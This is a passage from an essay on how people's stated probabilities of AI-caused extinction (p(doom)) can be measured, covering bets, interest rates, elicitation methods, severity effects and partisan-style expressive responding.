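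Caplan's second bet, in 2026, was with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. The real interest rate is about 19% a year or more, so the bet is harder to explain as an ordinary loan. A person who discounted future money at 2% a year would need a p(doom) of around 46% to break even. But people borrow at such rates when they need cash or want to pay for something urgent, and anyone who expected a catastrophe would consider trying to prevent it urgent.

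Borrowing money, as Caplan challenges other pessimists to do, isn't obviously rational for most of them. Suppose someone can borrow $100 for four years at a real interest rate of 10%, and puts the chance of extinction in that time at 20%. They will owe $146 if the world survives, so their expected repayment is $117. Unless they have a better use for the money now than later, they should turn down the loan until their probability passes 32%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% has even less reason to borrow. Pessimists might also not want a more expensive life. Not borrowing is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, as is a lab leader's decision to keep building AI.

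### What interest rates can and can't show

The bets suggest that extinction might affect borrowing and saving more generally. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates to find out what investors as a group expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect to be dead have none. If enough investors expected either, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In the simplest models,

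real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + annual risk of extinction

where γ is again the curvature of utility, and growth means the growth of consumption that people expect.

Chow and colleagues supported their claim about growth with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, showing that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. In the essay that preceded their paper, they observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

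The real interest rate combines impatience, expected growth and extinction risk, so it is as ambiguous as a single person's bets. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, a real rate of 5% could mean that investors expect 4% growth and no risk of extinction, or 1% growth and a 3% annual risk of extinction, which compounds to about 60% over 30 years. A low rate leaves less room for high growth or high risk, but only someone who already knows how impatient people are can draw that conclusion. Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower rates, because it leads people to save as a precaution.

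Critics have questioned the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades to life, people may want to save for them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled an economy in which the households that are richest when transformative AI arrives gain control of most of the AI's labour. Competition to be among those households could push interest rates to 10–16% beforehand, so even very high rates would not necessarily mean that investors feared extinction.

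Markets may also be slow to reflect the views of a worried minority. An investor who thinks everyone else is underestimating the danger can bet against long-term bonds, but will profit only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

The best evidence of how bond markets respond to AI is hard to reconcile with the simple model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around 30 dates on which leading labs released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields, the interest rates implied by the bonds' prices, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the simple model, yields should have risen if investors had taken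 those releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger.

In the paper's version of the model, the average release was associated with a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, or of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. The extreme outcome could be extinction or a world of such plenty that nobody needs savings. The fall in yields therefore doesn't show that investors' p(doom) fell unless we can rule out that they had become less hopeful about plenty.

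Andrews and Farboodi tested part of this by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. Two bonds that pay out on the same date both become worthless if humanity is extinct by then, so a change in the probability of extinction alone leaves the ratio of their prices unchanged. At longer maturities the ratio did change, so something besides the risk of extinction must have changed too. Because the risk of extinction does not affect such ratios, they cannot show how likely investors think extinction is.

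Other explanations don't require investors to have become more pessimistic about growth. The gains from AI may go mainly to rich households that save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The pattern also varies with the kind of model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The studies give good reason to think investors take AI seriously, but they don't establish a p(doom) for the market, let alone for any one investor.

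### Measuring credences without a payout

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must draw on more than people's choices. Researchers can ask people for their credence and, separately, about their values. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, did something similar in theory by also using the preferences a person would have if the probabilities were different. For AI, this would mean asking Ann whether she would stop development if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, then 3%, then 10%. Her answers would reveal her action threshold of 5% without relying on her actual p(doom). If she then stated a p(doom) of 20% but opposed a pause that she believed would work, her interviewers would know that her answers were inconsistent.

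Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, found that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique credence. Karni and David Schmeidler designed a system that does better by having people compare lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. They generalized it in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016). For AI, a person might have to say whether they would prefer a 10% chance of living through a catastrophe with a million dollars to some other lottery over outcomes and amounts of money. Nobody can give them what they choose, so they have no more incentive to answer carefully or honestly than when someone asks for their p(doom) directly.

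Tsakas's solution keeps real payments. In his version of the hospital example, a man is paralysed, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo. She cares enormously whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had. A researcher can therefore offer her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose these show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 80% if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. Her credence in recovery, q, must then satisfy

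0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5

so q is 25%. The same figures imply that she gives him a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the drug.

This could work for an AI catastrophe that left most people alive, if researchers could find an equivalent of the drug. It fails for extinction, because half of the bets would count only if everyone were dead. A method Karni proposed in 1999 fails for a similar reason. It uses extremely large payments to overcome people's stakes in the outcome, but no payment would matter to someone who would be dead by the time it was due.

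Forecasters can instead bet on events they expect to live through. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds the break-even probability is 20%. But the value of money may still depend on the outcome. If a dollar would be worth only half as much in such a boom, the break-even probability for MacAskill's side would rise to 33%. Smith's objection also applies, since someone whose savings were all in AI companies might bet against the boom as insurance while thinking it quite likely.

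A bet on growth also tests only one of the beliefs behind a p(doom). Two people might put the chance of explosive growth at 30%, while one thinks such growth would have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. The bet's outcome would give no reason to trust one of them over the other.

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters for predicting how a second group of capable forecasters will answer the same question. The organizers can pay as soon as the second group has answered, so forecasters don't have to wait until 2050 or survive a catastrophe to be paid. If forecasters expect the second group to think hard and get close to the truth, they can best predict its answer by thinking hard too. But a forecaster who expects the second group to be wrong earns the most by predicting its wrong answer. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, but he would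 have done best in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey by answering 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, because that was the median expert's answer.

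## How values and policy aims enter the stated number

A forecaster who wants to be paid, wants to prevent a disaster, or thinks a false alarm would do great harm can have a reason to state a probability that differs from their credence. People's aims can also affect the credence itself by influencing which arguments they read. This makes the convergence test harder to apply, because the test is about credences and we can observe only stated numbers.

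### The cost of being wrong

In the 1950s two philosophers disagreed about whether scientists can keep their values out of their conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

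Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting other people decide whether that is probable enough. To determine that the probability is p, he wrote, is simply to accept the hypothesis that it is p, which itself requires a value judgment.

Three years later, Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) nevertheless defended reporting only probabilities. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify a vet giving the vaccine to monkeys, but not a doctor giving it to children. If a scientist just accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, either the vet or the doctor will get bad advice. A standard high enough for the doctor would be too high for the vet. The scientist can instead give both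 the same probability and let each decide what to do.

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

Jeffrey seems to be right about credences. A person can have a credence of 0.1 without accepting any hypothesis about that credence, much as Yalcin's dog can expect a bone without having beliefs about its own expectations. But Rudner's argument applies to announcing a p(doom). Anyone who announces one has to decide when they have investigated enough, and if their opinion is vague, they have to choose one figure to represent it.

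Suppose a forecaster believes that a fuller investigation would support some figure between 0% and 20%, with every figure in that range equally likely. Their credence should be the average, 10%. But suppose they also think that announcing a figure that is too low does four times as much harm, per point of error, as announcing one that is too high. They would then minimize the expected harm by announcing 16%. That figure has an 80% chance of being too high and a 20% chance of being too low, and since the second mistake is four times as bad, the two risks balance. A forecaster with the same beliefs about the risk who thinks figures that are too high do four times as much harm should announce 4%. The two would appear to differ by a factor of four about the danger of AI, although both have a credence of 10%.

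Jeffrey's vaccine example shows the problem with adjusting the number this way. A government with an action threshold of 12% would stop AI development if it heard a forecast of 16%, and let it continue if it heard 10%. Its threshold already reflects how bad a catastrophe would be, so the first forecaster has made it count that severity twice.

### Experiments on severity

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their estimates this way. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed research on judgments in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In a 1979 experiment, Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner told people they were acting for either the buyer or the seller of a used car, then asked them to judge its "true" value from several estimates. Those acting for buyers gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for sellers gave more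 weight to the high ones. Weber illustrated the pattern with a vintage Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. With plausible weights, the same person would value it at $2,025 when buying and $2,275 when selling.

Weber and Denis Hilton found something similar with probabilities in 1990. People who considered themselves equally likely to get skin cancer and an upset stomach took a "slight chance" of skin cancer to mean a higher probability than a "slight chance" of an upset stomach. Weber's explanation is that underestimating a risk of cancer could be fatal, while overestimating it might only lead to unnecessary check-ups. This also implies that people will lower their estimates when overestimating is the worse mistake. Somebody who thinks alarm about AI would delay cures for major diseases might consider overestimating p(doom) the worse mistake.

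But "slight chance" is vague, so people might interpret it differently without changing their own view of the risk. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing everyone the same picture of an orchard, a grid of 2,236 coloured cells in which yellow cells represented trees with bad apples. They told some participants that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and others that they were only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random.

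People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. In the first experiment, with 73 participants after exclusions, the reported statistics imply an average difference of about 5 percentage points. Severity accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's average estimates. In two repetitions, with 100 and 227 participants, the difference was about 3 points, and severity accounted for 4% and 2% of the variation.

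Harris and colleagues then tested whether the estimates rose because somebody might act on them. All 192 participants read about poisonous apples. One group learned that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter, and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The other group learned that there was nothing more he could do. The first group's estimates averaged about 3 points higher. Another experiment, with 205 participants, was about debris falling from air force training flights over either a town or a wasteland. The average estimates fitted the prediction that severity matters only when an estimate might affect a decision (r = 0.22). But the most direct test of that prediction, the interaction between severity and control, was not statistically significant.

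If this explanation is right, p(doom) estimates are likely to include such adjustments, since the outcome is as severe as possible and people expect governments to act on the estimates. But an effect of 3 to 5 points could explain only a small part of the disagreement between somebody at 1% and somebody at 50%. The effect might be larger for AI, where nobody can estimate the answer by looking at a picture. The evidence is also inconsistent. In one experiment in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, people put the chance of a negative outcome at 45.7% on average and that of a neutral one at 37.2%, but the next experiment found no overall effect of severity.

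We can't tell from any of these experiments whether people thought the bad outcome more likely or only said so. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*. They recruited 363 professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia for two studies, gave each participant the numerical probability of some effect of bad weather, and asked what warning they would issue. Participants answered by choosing a cell on a grid, with rows for likelihood (very low to high) and columns for impact (minimal to severe). On average, they chose a higher likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones, even when the probabilities they were given were the same.

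These forecasters had been told the probability, and the grid gave them a separate way to indicate severity. The most natural explanation is that they adjusted the warning without changing their credence. But the result varied from country to country. In the main study it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, whereas the smaller pilot had found it in the Philippines and not in Indonesia. In Vietnam, 79% of the forecasters gave higher likelihood ratings overall to severe impacts, compared with 47% in the Philippines. (When Liefgreen and colleagues used the forecasters' own ratings of severity instead, they found the relationship in all four countries.)

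### Wording that influences the listener

A speaker can also influence what listeners predict and decide without changing the probability, by choosing a positive or a negative phrase. Positive phrases, such as "possible" and "probable", draw attention to the event happening, while negative ones, such as "doubtful" and "not certain", draw attention to its not happening (Teigen and Brun, 2003). The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property of a phrase its directionality, the subject of their earlier paper *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999).

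Someone with a credence of 10% in extinction could truthfully say either "AI could kill everyone" or "AI probably won't kill everyone". The first suggests that we should do something about it, and the second that we needn't. Two people who sound as though they disagree about the danger may therefore have the same credence and want different responses. Stating a number removes much of this ambiguity, but the speaker still has to choose between giving a p(doom) of 10% and giving a 90% chance of avoiding doom.

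### Avoiding the arguments

Values can affect a person's p(doom) before they have formed one. In his October 2026 post, Gowers admitted that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking hard about extinction from AI, because he feared it would confront him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that risk.

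He had done the same thing before. Long ago someone told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and kept eating meat. He put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for similar reasons, but finished it within 24 hours once another mathematician gave him a copy. He decided to think harder about the question when he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up.

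Avoiding arguments doesn't necessarily bias a person's credence. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and would feel obliged to act if it were above 8%. They think reading a book on the subject is equally likely to raise their credence to 9% or lower it to 1%. On average it would stay at 5%, so they have no reason to change it in advance. But reading the book carries a 50% chance of giving them an unwelcome duty, which they can avoid by not opening it.

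Someone who is sure that a book would raise their credence in AI catastrophe to 9% should already be at 9%, unless they expect the book to mislead them. So a person who says "I won't read that, because it would convince me" probably has a lower credence than they should by their own standards.

Someone who avoids the arguments can be sincere about their credence, yet might change it after reading them. A dispute with them about what to do might therefore end once everyone had the same information, and by the convergence test it would count as rooted in belief. But the difference in belief would have lasted partly because of what they wanted. On the other side, someone who has left a career to campaign against AI may likewise not be eager to read the best case that it is safe.

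It is hard to know how common Gowers's evasion is, because few people report their own so frankly. Psychologists have had trouble finding even simpler kinds of wishful thinking. When Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for it in about 1,300 probability judgments in 1995, people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30% of them. But their participants were judging evidence the experimenters gave them, while Gowers had trouble deciding to look at the evidence at all.

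### Numbers used to persuade

People also state probabilities to change policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives guesses undeserved authority. Their 2024 article in AI as Normal Technology contrasts p(doom) with risks that people can estimate properly. Insurers have records of past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones should happen, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has comparable data or theory for the loss of control over a superintelligent AI.

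They support this with results from a months-long tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Participants tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts ended with estimates of 12% or higher, and another quarter with estimates of 0.25% or lower. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%.

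We can't tell from those records whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one of them never goes below 1%. With the squared-error score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million. A forecaster could therefore have an outstanding record on elections and wars while overestimating one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold.

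This is a strong argument against treating a p(doom) as though it were an insurer's estimate. Their further claim that the scoring rules push estimates upwards is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a vague opinion should report the higher end of their range. Suppose the range runs from 0.01% to 10%, and each tenfold step seems equally likely. The middle of the range is about 0.3%, but the average is 1.4%, and reporting the average gives the best expected score. They acknowledge in a footnote that the middle may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a person's true belief. But anyone calculating expected harm needs the average, so 1.4% isn't an exaggeration for that purpose.

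Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but decline to examine the reasons they might underestimate it. They find the latter less persuasive, and they argue that the burden of proof lies with people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom. This is close to Rudner's argument that how much evidence we demand depends on which mistake we most want to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially concerned about needless restrictions. Somebody more concerned about extinction could accept everything they say about the quality of the evidence and still put the burden of proof on the companies building AI, so the disagreement about who bears that burden is about values.

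Harford is also sceptical about exchanging p(doom)s, and gives an example of a prediction that had nothing to do with accuracy. Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer for accurately foretelling a death at court, but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied, "I will die just three days before Your Majesty," and survived. Harford adds that even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but did not think seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

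People who use a p(doom) to persuade can still be sincere. A doctor who wants a smoker to quit may cite the chance of lung cancer because it is frightening, but the number can still be the doctor's honest estimate. Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill all humans. He may have hoped to change policy and also meant what he wrote. A speaker is sincere if the number they give matches their credence. If someone gave a higher figure in public than they gave anonymously for the same event, that would be good evidence that the public figure didn't match.

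Sincere estimates can still mislead when people choose which ones to publish. Someone who puts the chance of humanity losing control at 15% and the chance of extinction at 3% can honestly quote whichever figure suits the occasion, if they make clear which event they mean. And if researchers who think catastrophe is likely feel a duty to speak out while those who think it unlikely see no reason to, the average of the published estimates will be too high, even though nobody has exaggerated.

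### Asking about policies instead

Yudkowsky, a famous pessimist about AI, would like people to stop exchanging p(doom) estimates. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections, the most important of which is that the probability ought to depend on what people do. He also thinks that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop, that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort it. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign, since people use it to show which camp they belong to. He suggests asking instead, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

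One commenter's experience gives some support to this approach. He and another man had been arguing about the value of free speech and getting nowhere until the commenter described the mechanisms he wanted social media to have. They then quickly agreed on what to do. People who argue about p(doom) might likewise find that they support the same measures.

Other commenters found the question harder to answer than the one it was meant to replace. It doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could be a treaty, an American regulation or a decision by the leading labs. Several measures might be enough only in combination, and if two policies would each be enough, neither is necessary. One commenter asked readers to imagine somebody in 1875, 1920 or 1945 asking for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, and it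 would have been more useful to ask what would make peace more likely.

The word "prevent" is the biggest obstacle to separating beliefs from values. No policy would reduce the risk to zero, so each person has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose two people agree on all the probabilities in this table.

| Policy | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| No new policy | 20% |
| Compulsory outside audits | 12% |
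| Licences for the most powerful AI | 6% |
| A worldwide halt | 0.5% |

If the first person counts extinction as prevented once its probability is below 10%, they will answer "licences". If the second wants it below 1%, they will answer "a worldwide halt". They will seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, although they have the same beliefs. (One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that brought the probability down to 50%, but could not find the source.) The two people's answers also wouldn't show what they want governments to do, because a person can believe that only a worldwide halt would be enough and still oppose it as too costly or unjust.

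Asking people to fill in the right-hand column would be more informative. Some commenters who defended the use of numbers proposed something similar, asking for the probability of a bad outcome given a particular strategy for reducing the risk. Readers could then make Yudkowsky's comparison between policies and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as Jeffrey recommended for the vaccine.

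Even the first row would be hard to fill in. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article pointed out, we can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work to make their systems reliable and controllable so they can sell them. To estimate how dangerous AI would be without any new policy, a forecaster has to predict how much of that work companies would do and how much it would help.

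## Group allegiance in stated probabilities

Yudkowsky thinks people use their p(doom)s to signal which camp they belong to. Field observed that online debate about AI risk had begun to turn tribal, with people using "doomer" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible) as insults. But members of a camp can arrive at similar p(doom)s in several ways, some of which give no reason to distrust the numbers.

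### Why people in the same camp give similar numbers

People may answer a survey question to show support for a side rather than to report a belief, which is called expressive responding. Somebody whose credence in catastrophe is 5% might say 30% because that is what people who take AI risk seriously say, or 0.1% because they are tired of doomers. If many people do this, the camps' credences are closer together than the probabilities they state.

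Alternatively, belonging to a camp may change what people sincerely believe. They might look for flaws only in the other side's arguments, or stop looking once they find a reason to agree with their friends. Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler call this directionally motivated reasoning. They argue that it is the usual source of political misperceptions and that it limits how well corrections work. A dispute over a pause could then come from a difference in belief, as the convergence test defines it, and still persist despite a great deal of evidence.

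Selection could produce the same clusters even if nobody influenced anyone else. Someone who already thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has more reason to take a job in AI safety and will probably make friends there. Their colleagues will tend to have high p(doom)s too.

People may also adopt a number because they trust whoever gave it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* calls it "kinda reasonable" for people who won't study the arguments to defer to a rough consensus of those they trust. Most of us do this about medicine. But deference can put people who nearly agree into separate camps. Suppose three friends start with estimates of 5%, 20% and 50%, and another three with 1%, 2% and 6%. If everyone adopts the average of their own group, the first group will settle on 25% and the second on 3%. The two people who started at 5% and 6% will then be 22 percentage points apart.

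These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Does the stated number match the person's credence? | If people answer anonymously and try to be accurate | If researchers follow people over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive responding | no | the camps move closer together | stated numbers change with the audience |
| Identity-driven reasoning | yes | little changes, unless people reason more carefully | estimates move towards the camp's after people join |
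| Selection | yes | little changes | estimates already differ before people join |
| Deference | yes | little changes | estimates follow those of trusted peers, especially well-informed ones |

All four could be present in the same camp, and the mixture affects how the camp would respond to new evidence. If most members are deferring, convincing a few people they trust could change everyone else's estimates. If most are responding expressively, evidence might change their credences without changing the probabilities they state.

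### Paying partisans to be accurate

Political scientists in the United States have long studied expressive responding, because Democrats and Republicans disagree even about official statistics. American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican Ronald Reagan. A 1988 survey asked how unemployment had changed since 1980, and over 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

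Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether partisans really believe such answers. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, they asked people about unemployment, the federal debt and other economic facts. They paid a randomly chosen group $1 or $2 for each correct answer. Among partisans who weren't paid, 39.6% of answers were wrong in a way that suited the person's party and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction. The difference, 11.5 percentage points, was their measure of partisan bias. Among paid partisans, it was 6.1 points.

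Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found even larger effects. Paying participants for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half, and also paying them a smaller amount for "don't know" cut it by about 80%. Many partisans who gave an answer that suited their party were apparently aware that they didn't know the correct one. This is relevant to p(doom) because people who ask for one seldom encourage "I don't know" as an answer.

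Paying people for correct answers can reduce bias even if nobody was lying. In an example from Prior and colleagues, a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate infers that it must be high because Republicans control the White House. If she is offered money, she may realize that this is a poor way to guess and try a better one. Many people presumably also come up with a p(doom) on the spot, and someone who has never thought about the number might start from what people like them tend to say.

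Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found wrong answers that are much harder to explain as sincere errors. They showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which contained more people. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Biased reasoning about the economy or the news is unlikely to explain that mistake, because respondents could see the answer in the photographs.

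Other experiments have found much less expressive responding. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways of discouraging it among Republicans who said Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who endorsed a rumour about the September 11 attacks. Most seemed to mean what they said. Experiments on the claim that Trump won the 2020 election had a similar result. Payments, appeals for honesty and similar methods reduced the average difference between the parties by about a quarter across 44 American studies.

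The experiment most relevant to p(doom) is about forecasts. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes how the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government hadn't yet released. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. Among people who stood to win $2 for a correct prediction, the gap was 0.38, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. The money did make people spend longer on the questions and look up more information, so it seems to have motivated them, but they still disagreed. (Payment can matter more than this for predictions. In an experiment on expected inflation, it narrowed the gap between the parties by about 70%.)

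A gap that remains when people are paid to answer accurately could still come from group membership. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes research suggesting that Republicans and Democrats seek out slanted news and then sincerely adopt false beliefs that flatter their party. People in AI safety and people in AI companies also read different authors, so their honest opinions could still differ widely.

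### Questions that measure identity

In 2015 the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that some factual questions measure people's identity more than their knowledge. His main example was asking Americans whether human activity is warming the planet. Liberals and conservatives with high scores on a test of science comprehension were further apart on this question than those with low scores. If the question measured knowledge, people who understood science better should have been more likely to agree.

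Kahan then reworded the questions to ask what climate scientists believe. People who understood science better now answered more of them correctly, whatever their politics, and conservatives who rejected human-caused warming often knew that climate scientists accept it. Similarly, many religious Americans who say that humans did not develop from earlier animals will answer correctly if the question begins "According to the theory of evolution".

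His explanation is that an ordinary person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a person with the wrong opinion can lose their friends' respect. It therefore makes sense for each person to think as their group does, even though everyone suffers if governments get climate policy wrong. People who are good at reasoning are also good at finding reasons for their group's view. Prior and colleagues found a related pattern among partisans. Those who knew most about politics gave the most biased answers, but only when nobody encouraged them to be accurate.

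The same incentives apply to most people with a p(doom). A software engineer who raises theirs from 2% to 20% will not affect what happens to humanity, but may make conversations with colleagues awkward. Heads of AI labs and government advisers have more reason to be accurate, because their mistakes could be disastrous, but they also have stronger social and financial reasons to agree with colleagues.

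Researchers could use a version of Kahan's method to test whether a question about AI measures identity. They could ask people for their own p(doom) and for what the median expert in a particular survey said. If doomers and accelerationists who knew more about AI gave more accurate answers about the survey but more extreme p(doom)s in opposite directions, identity would be a plausible explanation. Another would be that people who know a lot about AI have had more time to choose whom to trust.

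### Why payment doesn't transfer to extinction

The American experiments worked because the researchers either had the answer already or would have it within months. A forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't be scored for decades if no catastrophe happens, and a payment due in 2050 gives people little incentive today. If the question were about extinction, payment would also reward everyone for answering 0%, so the two camps' answers would converge without showing what either had believed.

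Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait, but it is a poor test of group allegiance. Forecasters who expect the second group to come from their own camp have an incentive to give that camp's usual number.

Researchers can encourage accuracy without paying for it. In their 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told some respondents only that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer accurately. This reduced partisan bias from 9.9 points to 3.4, while paying $2 per correct answer reduced it to 3.8. The same appeal might reduce bias less when people state their p(doom), because they can't search their memory for the right answer or expect to learn it at the end of the survey.

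Another method is to let people express themselves before asking for a probability. David Gal and Derek Rucker gave the example of a restaurant with terrible food and excellent service. A customer who is asked only about the service may call it terrible to complain about the food, but will probably judge it more fairly if they can rate the food first. Similarly, people could say what they think of AI companies, or of those who campaign against them, before estimating the chance of catastrophe. This approach has a mixed record in American politics, and it requires researchers to guess correctly what people are eager to say.

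The wording of the question may matter too. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in their economic questions, partisan bias seemed to increase, and the effect of payments and appeals fell by about half, though that drop could easily have been due to chance. Similarly, "What's your p(doom)?" might be more likely to remind people of their camp than a question about the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050.

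### Dismissing people and following peers

One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complained that p(doom) encourages "evaporative cooling, in both directions". The phrase compares a group that drives out its moderates to a liquid that cools as its most energetic molecules escape. People with a low p(doom) often say that anyone whose number is too high should be ignored, and people with a high p(doom) say the same about numbers that are too low. Suppose five members of a group have p(doom)s of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%, which average 24%. If the two with the lowest numbers leave because they are tired of being called naive, the average rises to 35% without anybody changing their mind.

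This is one person's impression, and nobody in the discussion measured how often it happens. Ignoring people because of their p(doom) isn't always tribal. Someone who is confident that the risk is at least 10% has some reason to think that a person who says 0.001% hasn't understood the problem, just as a doctor would doubt a colleague who thought smoking was harmless. But if people on both sides reason this way, neither side will hear about its mistakes from the other.

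In one study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their views about the risk. Whether their peers would change their minds over time was a highly informative crux for both groups. The institute concluded that people's social and intellectual groups can be important predictors of what they believe about AI risk.

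People who reason well could give this answer too, so it isn't necessarily an admission of tribalism. Suppose someone with a p(doom) of 20% believes that their peers are four times as likely to lower their estimates if AI will turn out safe as if it will cause a catastrophe. If they learn that their peers have lowered their estimates, they should lower their own to about 6%. They don't need to know what convinced their peers, as long as they trust them to respond to good evidence. The person and their peers could also change their estimates together without influencing each other, because everyone would hear about a spectacular failure or success in alignment.

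Deference becomes a mistake when people count the same evidence more than once. If ten friends raise their p(doom) after hearing one persuasive talk, a person who treats this as ten independent judgments will become too confident. The mistake is easy to make with published numbers, because they don't show who influenced each estimate.

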